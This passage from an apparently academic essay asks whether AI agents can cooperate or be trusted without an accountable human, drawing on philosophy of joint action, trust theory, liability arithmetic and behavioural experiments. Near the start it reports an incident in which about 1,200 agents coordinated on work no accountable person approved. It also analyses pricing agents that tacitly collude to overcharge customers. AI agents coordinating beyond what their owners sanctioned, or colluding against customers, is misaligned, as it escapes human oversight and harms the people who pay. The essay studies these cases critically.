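Cooperation that no owner wanted can also harm outsiders. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents worked together on something that no accountable person had approved, which hurt some agents' work on their own tasks. A commentary from Social Europe argues that AI developers respond to incentives much as their agents do, because markets reward developers for making AI more capable and autonomous. If so, a developer that answers mainly to investors may give its agents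 more freedom than is safe for other people.

### Making the owners pay

A defender of the protective reading can reply that the law should change what the owners stand to lose. If a yard's owner has to pay for overcharging, the owner also has a stake in how the agent treats customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state this requirement as a version of the deterrence condition, with the extra profit from collusion as the gain.

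Each yard gains 25 a week from colluding. If an authority penalizes one week of collusion in ten, the fine has to be at least 250 per penalized week to cancel that gain. If the yards only have to compensate their customers, each owes half of 175, or 87.5, and the authority has to penalize about 29% of the colluding weeks.

A high price alone doesn't show that AI agents are colluding. Competition law is aimed at agreements between people, as Tran and Yu note, and two agents that only watch each other's prices haven't made one. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude and is told that it wouldn't. Several such merchants could use the same model in good faith and still overcharge their customers. If a court requires proof that they intended this, the chance of a penalty is close to zero, and hardly any fine is large enough to deter it.

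The authorities may not accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This would push companies to find out what their pricing software does. But a company that has checked its software carefully and found nothing has still made no agreement with its rival.

The law could instead penalize high prices whatever the owner intended. Keppo and colleagues favour judging pricing agents by their results, because high prices are what harm customers and nobody can reliably determine a model's reasons. But the authority would then have to work out what the competitive price would have been, which is difficult. Suppose it penalizes 10% of weeks when yards collude, but also 5% of weeks when they compete. Colluding then raises the chance of a fine by only 5 percentage points, so the fine has to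 be 500 to cancel a gain of 25. An honest yard would pay an average of 25 a week in mistaken fines, an eighth of its profit.

Tran and Yu's test could reduce such mistakes because it shows whether a rival really punishes a price cut. To use it, the authority would need working copies of both agents and a realistic simulation of their market. The test would also clear sellers whose prices are high only because their agents misread the market. Clearing them is reasonable if the purpose is to punish cartels, but the customers would still pay 25.

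An owner who expects to be penalised for high prices could give the agent a shorter horizon, show it summaries instead of its rival's full price history, or choose a different kind of algorithm. In the experiments, each of these changes lowered prices in at least some markets. This supports the protective reading, because owners have a reason to make such changes only if they answer for what customers pay, not just for profits.

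Some remedies don't depend on the owners' incentives or on proof of intent. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting the data that competitors share, encouraging them to use different algorithms, and checking whether a merger would give sellers the same pricing objectives. These measures make it harder for the agents to cooperate, but a public authority would have to impose them.

The customers are unlikely to do much on their own, because someone who buys one load of timber a week pays 5 too much, far less than a lawsuit costs. Neither yard has a reason to report the other. Unless customers can sue as a group, they depend on an authority to add up their losses and bring the case for them.

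## Whether trust and cooperation require someone answerable

When two timber yards' AI agents keep the price at 25, they are cooperating in the game theorists' sense. On the constitutive reading of the necessity claim, agents cooperate only if someone has to answer when one side lets the other down. Without such a person, the timber yards' agents are not cooperating, and neither are two honest traders' agents.

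That reading needs an account of what cooperation involves beyond good outcomes and why that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* suggests one reason it might matter, which is that laws people make together have a different status from laws one person imposes on everyone. But philosophers disagree about what acting together requires, and only some think it requires answerability.

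### Joint commitment and shared intention

Suppose José and Marta are walking to the bank together, and José stops halfway. Gilbert points out in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that Marta is in a position to demand an explanation, tell him to keep walking or rebuke him, which isn't obviously true of a passer-by. José also needs Marta's agreement to go home, unless they understood from the start that either could leave.

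Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, an idea she was already developing in *Walking Together* (1990). Two people form one when each openly expresses readiness to commit and both know that they have done so. They have then decided together what each ought to do, so each is entitled to hold the other to it, and neither can cancel it alone. The obligation isn't moral. Two burglars who plan a job together owe each other their parts, even though neither should go through with it.

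On this account, the timber yards' agents aren't acting together if each only watches the other's prices, because neither has expressed readiness for anything. Competition law makes a similar distinction when defining an agreement. An ordinary sale seems closer to joint action, because the supplier's agent accepts an order, the buyer's agent can ask where the timber is, and neither can cancel the deal alone. Whether they have formed a joint commitment depends on whether a program's message expresses readiness or only resembles a message that would. Gilbert describes forming a joint commitment as a broadly psychological process. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines joint commitment in a formal language of belief, action and time. A program could in principle satisfy that definition, but only if some of its internal states count as beliefs.

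The constitutive reading gets little support whether or not AI agents can form joint commitments. If they can, they answer to each other, and no human has to be involved. If they can't, having an identifiable owner with a lot to lose doesn't give them the ability. The owners could still commit to each other and use the agents as tools, since Gilbert allows people to commit in advance to whatever an agreed process decides. In that case the furniture maker and the supplier are cooperating, and both are humans who answer for what they do. This is probably the best version of the constitutive reading, but it still doesn't require a stake, because Marta can rebuke José without being able to fine him.

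In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman requires less. He agrees that a stable and convenient pattern isn't enough. In a 2008 draft, *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, he imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks beside them at the same pace. All three avoid bumping into each other. They are in equilibrium, because each does the best they can given how the others move, but the stranger isn't walking with the friends.

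What the friends have, according to Bratman, is a shared intention. For two people travelling to Boston, he thinks the following is sufficient:

- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car.
- Each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and to respond to what the other does.
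- Each will normally keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
- All of this is largely out in the open.

The list does not include obligations. A traveller who plans to catch a plane and then deliberately misses it is irrational, but has not necessarily wronged anyone. Bratman's 2008 draft describes two admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand who sing together after telling each other that neither has any obligation to continue. Bratman thinks people who act together often hold each other accountable, but that the point of sharing an intention is to coordinate.

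Gilbert could reply that the singers do have a commitment, but one they have agreed either may end. She says something similar about two people who walk together for as long as it suits them both. Another of Bratman's cases, an audience that bursts into applause without any signal, is harder for her because nobody has expressed readiness to anyone. However, it is also less obvious that the audience is acting together.

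The language models that cooperated in CoopEval's repeated games were each trying to maximise their own points, so they seem closer to the stranger than to the friends. A buyer's agent that would cancel the payment once the lorry had left also seems closer to the stranger, because it doesn't intend the exchange to go through. An agent that warned the customer about a late lorry and rearranged the delivery to keep the factory open would come closer to sharing an intention. Bratman identifies intentions by what they do, such as ruling out incompatible options and prompting a search for means, and a program could have states that do these things. The OpenAI agents that reportedly ended their own runs to get information for others may fit his list better than many commercial sales do, though the reports don't establish what those agents intended.

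If Bratman is right, a defender of the constitutive reading can fairly say that two agents in equilibrium are not yet cooperating in the stricter sense, because they lack a shared intention. But they could have one without anyone being accountable for it.

### Answering to a person

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall explains what answering to someone involves, using the example of a man standing on your foot. You might tell him that you are in pain, which is a reason for anyone nearby to help. Or you might demand that he move because he has no right to stand there. The demand is addressed to him and claims authority over him. It also assumes that he can treat that authority as a reason to move, apart from anything you might do to him if he stays. Darwall sees accountability as a relation between persons who can make such demands of each other and recognise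 them.

To be accountable in this sense, the supplier's AI agent would have to accept that the buyer has a right to the timber, and deliver for that reason. The threat of forfeiting a bond may keep the agent honest even if it doesn't accept that right. A language model can easily write an apology that sounds as if it does, but it is much harder to tell whether the buyer's right has any influence on its next delivery. Making the owner accountable doesn't make the agent accountable, because then it is the owner who recognises the buyer's claim.

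Darwall's account supports half of the constitutive reading. It explains why even a well-designed penalty might not secure a response to the other party's authority, but having something at stake doesn't secure it either. A supplier who delivers only to avoid a fine isn't responding to the customer's authority, however large the fine. The account also doesn't limit persons to human beings, so an AI system that could recognise claims and act on them would count as a person.

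Darwall proposed his conditions to explain moral obligation, and they are very demanding as a definition of cooperation. A human supplier who cares only about next month's order would not meet them. Anyone who uses them to deny that AI agents cooperate must also deny that people cooperate in much of ordinary business.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, separates trust from reliance, a distinction that bears on the common claim that AI agents can't cooperate because nobody can trust them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had overslept one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trust means depending on another person's goodwill, so breaking it is a betrayal. She adds that shoppers who no longer trust each other may still rely on security guards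 to frighten off anyone who would poison the food.

By this standard, two AI agents probably rely on each other without trust. The furniture maker's agent may correctly expect a 98% chance of delivery. If the timber doesn't come, the agent has been unlucky or has misjudged the supplier, but it hasn't been betrayed unless the supplier's agent had goodwill it could depend on. Like Baier's guards, the prospect of a fine on the supplier's owner gives customers a reason to rely on the supplier but not to trust it.

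*(E)-Trust and Its Function* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what trust is for. It argues that trust helps people cope with their vulnerability to others, but only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. The article allows that animals and institutions might respond, but denies that narrow AI systems can, and advises people to direct their trust to those who can be responsible for it. Since institutions may qualify, the trusted party needn't be an individual human. It is less clear how the argument applies to more general AI agents. One could test whether such an agent takes more care after learning that somebody depends on it, although on Baier's account its reason for doing so would also matter.

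The political scientist Russell Hardin gives a less demanding account of trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argues that I trust you when I think you have an interest in taking my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. The furniture maker can trust the supplier in this sense if the supplier wants next month's order. Two AI agents can also meet this condition, without a human answering for either, if each gives enough weight to future dealings. But an agent launched only to buy one load of timber has no relationship to protect, so any trust in that sale is between the companies.

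Of these accounts, Hardin's comes closest to the claim that cooperation requires an accountable human, because it requires the trusted party to have something at stake. However, the stake doesn't have to be a human's, and nobody has to demand an explanation. This kind of trust can also harm others. For example, two yards trust each other in Hardin's sense if each keeps its prices high because it wants the other to do the same next week, but their customers pay more as a result.

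*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) criticises a European Commission expert group for encouraging people to establish a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan worries that people attribute human moral activities to software. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "trust", but cooperation doesn't always require trust. A furniture maker can buy timber from a supplier it doesn't trust, as long as it has some other reason to expect delivery.

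### Whether accountability can replace trust

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that nobody should trust AI and that nobody needs to. She defines trust as a relation between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing what the other will do. AI is a set of software techniques, so its only peers are other software techniques, which don't trust anything. In her slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cooperation*, she describes moral agents as approximate peers who enforce responsibilities on each other. An AI system can't take part in this enforcement as people do, because legal deterrence depends on how people suffer when they lose status, liberty or property.

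Bryson argues in *Posts in 2018* that we don't need trust if we know who is at fault. Her alternative is to keep good records and hold the people behind the system to account. Societies have done this with banks and governments for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are harder to inspect than software. Bryson notes that after every death involving a driverless car up to 2018, the public learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did.

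This is a strong case for keeping humans liable, but it counts against the constitutive reading as a claim about trust. If records and liability can replace trust, people can benefit from AI systems they don't trust. The argument about peers is also weaker when both parties are AI agents, because they are each other's peers by her definition. Only the premise that software doesn't trust rules out trust between them. An agent does at least some of what a trusting person does if it accepts a promise, acts on it and changes supplier when the other side breaks it, though Baier would call this reliance rather than trust.

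Reliance may be enough for exchange. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023) gives the example of Uber, where a passenger and a driver who have never met can be confident that neither will cheat or attack the other, because both are under constant surveillance and competing for good ratings. Neither needs to know anything about the other's character. But the driver is still accountable, since the company can identify them and they may lose work after a bad rating. The blockchain sale of a puzzle's solution is a better example of reliance without accountable people.

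Cranefield and Oren suggest a different reply to Bryson, which is to build agents that can demand and give explanations. Following work on public administration, they divide the process into three phases: one party reports what it did, the other questions the report, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and may impose a remedy. The reporting agent also has to prepare, for example by choosing a plan that leaves a log and deciding what to record. The remedy can be a penalty, but it can also be compensation, a corrected delivery or a change that prevents the failure from happening again.

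In the imaginary earthquake operation, a human is also held to account. After the late delivery, the operator postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often, and several drones later stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a maintenance technician about the risks. A new rule requires operators to ask in future. The same procedure therefore covers people and robots, and improves the operation in both cases.

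When a furniture maker buys timber, its agent could ask the supplier's agent why the lorry was late, compare the answer with the supplier's records and insist on a second delivery. If the two agents had formed a joint commitment, this would satisfy much of what Gilbert describes. For Darwall, it would also matter whether the supplier's agent recognised the demand as legitimate or simply ran its complaints procedure. The furniture maker probably cares more about whether the explanation is true, so a record that the supplier cannot alter would be more useful than an eloquent answer.

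Cranefield and Oren present this as a research agenda, not a working system. They expect a rational agent to prioritize goals it has to answer for, to avoid sanctions. This works only if sanctions affect the agent's choices, and the experiments on language models leave that in doubt. But the agenda shows that engineers could try to build AI agents that answer for their conduct, so defenders of the constitutive reading can't simply assume that only humans can.

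### Who bears the remaining risk

Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, makes a stronger claim about people who work with AI systems. The preprint argues that stable cooperation between them is "impossible without institutional infrastructure that distributes residual risk". Residual risk is the harm that can still result from the system's errors, which at present falls almost entirely on the user and the user's institution. Relying on the system is justified only if, on average,

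value of information − interaction cost − residual liability > 0

The value of information is what the user gains by consulting the system, and the interaction cost is mainly time and effort. Residual liability is the loss people can expect to bear when the output is wrong, which depends on the rules about who pays. Codreanu's main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in which a lawyer who relied on a language model's fabrications faced sanctions, while the model faced none.

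Suppose consulting a model is worth 100 to a lawyer on average and takes time worth 20. A wrong answer causes a loss of 2,000.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Lawyer's share of the loss | Net value to the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All of it | 100 − 20 − 200 = −120 |
| 10% | A quarter | 100 − 20 − 50 = 30 |
| 1% | All of it | 100 − 20 − 20 = 60 |

Either sharing the loss or making the model more reliable can make it worth using. A lawyer who bears the whole loss of 2,000 still gains on average if fewer than 4% of answers are wrong, because the expected loss is then less than the benefit of 80. So impossibility doesn't follow from the inequality. Codreanu accepts that better calibrated systems, which signal uncertainty more accurately, increase the value of information without changing who is liable. The lawyer could also check the answers. If checking costs 30 and catches every error, the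 lawyer comes out 50 ahead even when one answer in ten is wrong.

Codreanu could reply that the lawyer needs institutions to find out how reliable the model is. For errors of this size, that is manageable. If 74 randomly chosen answers all turn out to be correct, the lawyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4%. An independent laboratory could check the answers without sharing any of the losses. But if one wrong answer would cost 800,000, the error rate has to be below 1 in 10,000, and showing that would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row. Insurance or shared liability may then be the only practical way to make reliance worthwhile. The claim is therefore much more plausible for rare disasters than for cooperation in general.

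Redistribution can also make matters worse. In the second row of the table, the lawyer gains 30 by using the model, but someone else now pays 150. Together they lose 120, as much as the lawyer lost alone in the first row. Moving the loss does some good if the new payer can make the model more reliable, as a developer might. Moving it to someone who can't, such as a client, only encourages the lawyer to use a bad system. Codreanu criticises organisations that pass these risks to users while keeping the profits. That criticism is a sound argument for the protective reading, but it doesn't establish that people and AI systems can't cooperate without redistribution.

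### How people treat a machine with a human behind it

People care whether there is a human behind a machine. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, classified 160 earlier studies and found that 132 didn't tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an online experiment with 1,198 people, 899 of whom made decisions. Some chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a passive partner, one of which gave the chooser more. Others played a version in which the partner first made a kind or unkind move. The researchers varied only who the partner was and who received its money.

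| Partner | Who received its money | Chose to share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants weren't told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Participants who were ahead would give up about £0.53 to raise a human partner's payoff by £1, about £0.31 if the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person, and almost nothing if no person benefited. They also returned kindness only when a person received the money.

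Von Schenk and colleagues report standardised effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 0.07 and 0.10 for the differences between a human partner and a machine with a human beneficiary, and more than 1 for the differences between a human partner and the other machines. These effect sizes are hard to reconcile, because the 0.07 corresponds to a gap of 5.6 percentage points, while the gap between the human partner and the machine with no information is 15.5 points, less than three times as large. The percentages are probably a better guide.

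When participants didn't know who received the money, about 42% of them conveniently believed that nobody did, compared with 18% of a separate group who read the same instructions but had no money to divide.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people take advantage of an AI partner that cooperates. In their trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player got nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Nearly 2,000 people took part in the nine experiments, which also included several other games.

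| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (the worst outcome is when neither gives way) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt (cheating a cooperator doesn't pay) | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final move | 43% | 22% |

The participants didn't expect the AI to treat them worse than a human would. In the trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI to cooperate and 79% expected a human to. Participants exploited the AI because they could gain by doing so, and in the reciprocity game those who exploited a kind AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a kind human. The difference in the stag hunt was not significant, which fits this explanation. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are weaker than they look, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests. Both differences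 would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

In some of the later experiments, participants learned that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, but they still exploited it in the trust game. This seems to conflict with the finding that people are more generous when a human benefits. Perhaps people care less about an institution than about a person. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, participants read that the programmer's share went to the programmer, although it actually went into a research budget.

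These experiments tested how people treat machines, so they provide little evidence about how AI agents would treat each other. The participants held back because they cared about the person who would lose, or because they would have felt guilty. An agent instructed to maximise its own points may neither care nor feel guilt. The human's role was also different from the one the necessity claim requires. In the timber sale, that role is to answer for the supplier's agent if it cheats. In the experiments, the human was a beneficiary on the victim's side, who received money but didn't answer for anything.

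A more relevant experiment would be to tell language models that a person receives their partner's points and see whether the models cheat less. If they do, the furniture maker would be safer when the supplier's agent has been told that a person would bear the loss, even if nobody could trace the supplier.
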